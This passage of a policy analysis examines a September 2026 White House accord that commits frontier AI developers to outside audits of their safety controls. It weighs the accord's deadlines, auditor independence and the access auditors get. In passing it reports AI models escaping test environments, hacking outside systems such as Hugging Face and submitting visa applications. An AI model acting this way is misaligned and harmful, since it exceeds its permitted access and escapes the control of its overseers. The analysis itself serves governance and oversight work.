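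The timing of changes to AI safety frameworks only partly supports this worry. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its narrow reading of the cybersecurity safeguards the same month. But xAI dropped its specific thresholds in August 2025, when the bill was before the legislature and the governor had not yet signed it. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, and competition could also explain why it dropped its commitment.

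The size of the fine also counts against the theory. A $1 million penalty is probably too small to make a leading developer rewrite its policy, though it may also be too small to make the developer follow that policy. Lawsuits like Bonta's could matter more because they put more money at stake and expose internal documents.

This evidence is too thin to show that legal liability has weakened companies' promises. A better test would compare the same clauses before the bill appeared and after it took effect, at companies covered by SB 53 and at similar companies outside it. That would be difficult because there are few frontier developers and the law covers most of the largest.

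Legislators could set minimum requirements so that companies could not lower their legal risk by promising less. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill that goes further and would slow down AI development.

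## The September 2026 White House accord on frontier AI

On September 29, 2026, six AI developers signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to have outside auditors check their safety controls. The 2023 White House commitments had brought in outsiders only to test models and report flaws. President Donald Trump called the new accord "morally binding" but announced no penalty for breaking it. In December the companies accepted deadlines for hiring the auditors. They set no date for finishing the audits, and the accord does not require them to publish the results.

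### What the companies signed

Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps a copy. News reports use two names for the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

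Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Mistral did not sign either, and no Chinese developer did.

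Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
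3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies already check their financial accounts in much this way. But American law makes a committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring its auditor, and restricts what else the auditor may sell to the company. It also created a separate body to inspect audit firms. The accord has similar layers of checks but does not include these rules.

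The clause about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

### Five promises with dates

The accord had no deadlines for about nine weeks. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to five steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the table shows how an outsider might judge each one.

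| Promise | Good evidence that a company kept it | Who could see the evidence | How a company could keep it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026 | The team's powers, and a record of tests it stopped or changed | The board and the auditor | Give existing staff a new title |
| Hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name and the terms of its contract | Anyone, if the company publishes them | Agree to a very narrow audit |
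| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026 | A list of specific controls, each with a date | Anyone | Announce general aims |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027 | The written standards, and tests showing that staff apply them | The board and the auditor, unless the company publishes them | Write down what staff already do |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027 | Minutes showing what the committee asked for and what changed | The directors | Hold a short meeting before the auditor has found anything |

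A monitoring team is useful only if it can overrule people who want to move faster. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Some people at OpenAI had evidently noticed the danger, so the company did not lack people to raise the alarm. The best evidence of whether the new team can overrule executives would be a log of its objections and how executives answered each one.

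The auditor's job seems to have become vaguer since September. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. But *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a December White House statement that describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm could do that by reading the company's own test summaries, without testing any of the controls. The wording may just be loose, but a company that wanted an easy audit could cite it.

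The roadmap is the only one of the five promises that a company can't fulfill in private, because it requires a public announcement. A useful roadmap might promise that from March 1 every hacking test will run on machines with no route to the internet. If a model then reached the internet during such a test in April, the company would clearly have missed its target. If the company had promised only to "strengthen isolation over time", it would have no deadline to miss.

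The written standards are harder to judge from outside, but an auditor could test them against recent failures, since standards that would have missed those are unlikely to catch the next one. Anthropic, for example, could recreate the conditions of its four known incidents and let the auditor see whether the new controls stop the model or raise an alarm.

The promise about the board is the weakest. According to the statement, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word. The standards are due on the same day as the meeting, and an auditor hired at the end of December would have had only a month to work, so the committee's first review will probably rest on what the company's own staff tell it. The committee may also have limited independence at a company such as Meta, where the founder controls most of the votes and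 can replace directors.

### What the audit terms leave open

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound, and the earlier schemes support it.

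The accord is weaker on auditor independence than the EU's Digital Services Act because it does not restrict auditors' fees or their other business with the company, as the Act does. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging. A developer could hire such a firm, call it external and meet the December deadline. Even a firm with no such ties would have a reason to please the developer if the developer chooses and pays it, as the Global Network Initiative's assessors have with their clients.

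Access matters at least as much. Suppose 20 of a developer's 200 test environments have a flaw that could let a model reach the internet. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about an 89% chance of picking at least one with the flaw. If the developer chooses which 20 to show, the auditor may find nothing wrong and can truthfully report that every control it examined worked. An auditor would also need the complete record of incidents. If California's allegations are true, an auditor who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed most of the company's losses of control.

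It is also unclear which standards an auditor would apply. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one set shared by all six companies or a separate set written by each. If each company writes its own, one might require an alarm within an hour of a model leaving its test environment and another within a week, and both could pass. This is a realistic worry because EY accepted Meta's own definitions of vague legal terms in its European audits. The same audit might also mean much less at Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, than at Anthropic.

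Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, so a company could announce an independent audit of its controls without disclosing what the auditor examined or found. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and wants reports to state their scope, limits and any important problems. California's SB 53 helps a little, because it forbids large developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to describe their use of outside assessors. A developer could be fined for inventing a clean audit, but could probably withhold an unfavourable report on its controls.

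The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan notes. An auditor hired on December 31 could still be at work a year later without the company having broken any promise. The EU requires an audit every year, and even the voluntary Global Network Initiative assesses its members every two to three years.

### What employees may tell an auditor

An outside check also depends on what employees feel free to say. An auditor can ask for documents only if it knows or suspects that they exist, and it often learns about a failed test or an ignored warning from an employee. Staff might be an auditor's only source for evidence like the reported warnings at OpenAI.

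A developer has good reasons to control some information, since details of its security could help an attacker, and an auditor may not need all of it. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, they will repeat the official account, and the auditor may never learn what they left out.

An audit contract could protect both the company's secrets and its staff. It could list what staff may share without asking, name someone to decide quickly about the rest, and forbid the company to punish staff for answering the auditor honestly. It could also require the auditor to tell the board about every refusal. California protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general, but the accord has no comparable protection for those who speak to an auditor.

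The evaluator also needs to be free to draw conclusions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, they had agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. An auditor under the accord could not accept that condition, because it is supposed to assess how effective the controls are.

### The task force that follows the accord

Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is one reader of the accord that has power over the companies. It formally adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around February 12, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline, so the task force will be able to see which companies missed deadlines before it finishes its work.

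*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and that he and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the accord. It also reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

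According to Stan, the leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports of incidents, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not specify a punishment, and they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The warning still has some force, because the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But officials could learn a lot from the companies in confidence and publish none of it. The accord might then restrain the companies without giving customers, investors or researchers any way to check.

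The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The advisers could fill several of the gaps by recommending terms for the audits.

### A start or a substitute

Supporters can fairly point out that the companies signed quickly, within about two months of the public learning of the Hugging Face attack, while Congress remained at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

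A voluntary text is also easier to adapt. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, yet California officials said its definition of a critical incident did not cover the July attack. The accord addresses that kind of behaviour directly because its drafters could respond to the attack. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

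Several signatories, including Amodei, describe the accord as only a start, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

Critics doubt that the second step will come. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done. This resembles the transparency trap Hess describes, in which a government relies on a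 weak measure and so does not consider stronger ones.

The deadlines are a point in the supporters' favour, since the 2023 commitments had none. In January 2027 a journalist will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, and silence will be hard to explain. But the promises that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. A company can hire a respectable auditor, publish a roadmap and convene its directors while its test environments remain as leaky as they were in July.

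The accord's effect on the timing of legislation is harder to predict. If an audit finds serious faults and becomes public, it could give legislators the evidence they lack. If all six companies announce that they have passed, opponents of regulation will cite the result, regardless of how much the auditors were allowed to see.

### Who would set the standards

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings could grow into an industry standards body, but the accord does not create one or give outside groups a place in the meetings.

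Desai wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications for auditors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality. Desai also wants the cost to stay low enough for smaller developers. A permanent body would be well suited to these tasks, because someone has to decide whether a firm is qualified and investigate complaints about poor audits.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association, is one candidate, but its membership does not match the accord's. At the end of 2024 it included Amazon and Microsoft, which have not signed, but not Nvidia or xAI. The forum also represents the companies that the auditors would be judging.

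The accounting profession has begun to offer an alternative. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over customer data, with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai calls this promising, and the repeated testing suits products that change quickly. But a certificate for an agent that a business buys would not show whether its developer can contain a far more capable model during training. Auditors of frontier developers will need people who understand how models behave as well as people who can examine a company's records.

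The government might take on the role instead. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan by Trump for a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. It is unclear how the board would relate to the task force.

A standards body, whoever runs it, would do the most good if it also chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund, as the Brennan Center proposed after the 2024 election accord. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing a client for reporting bad news. The companies would have to give up some control. They would also need legal advice, because competitors who agree on how to develop their products may violate antitrust law.
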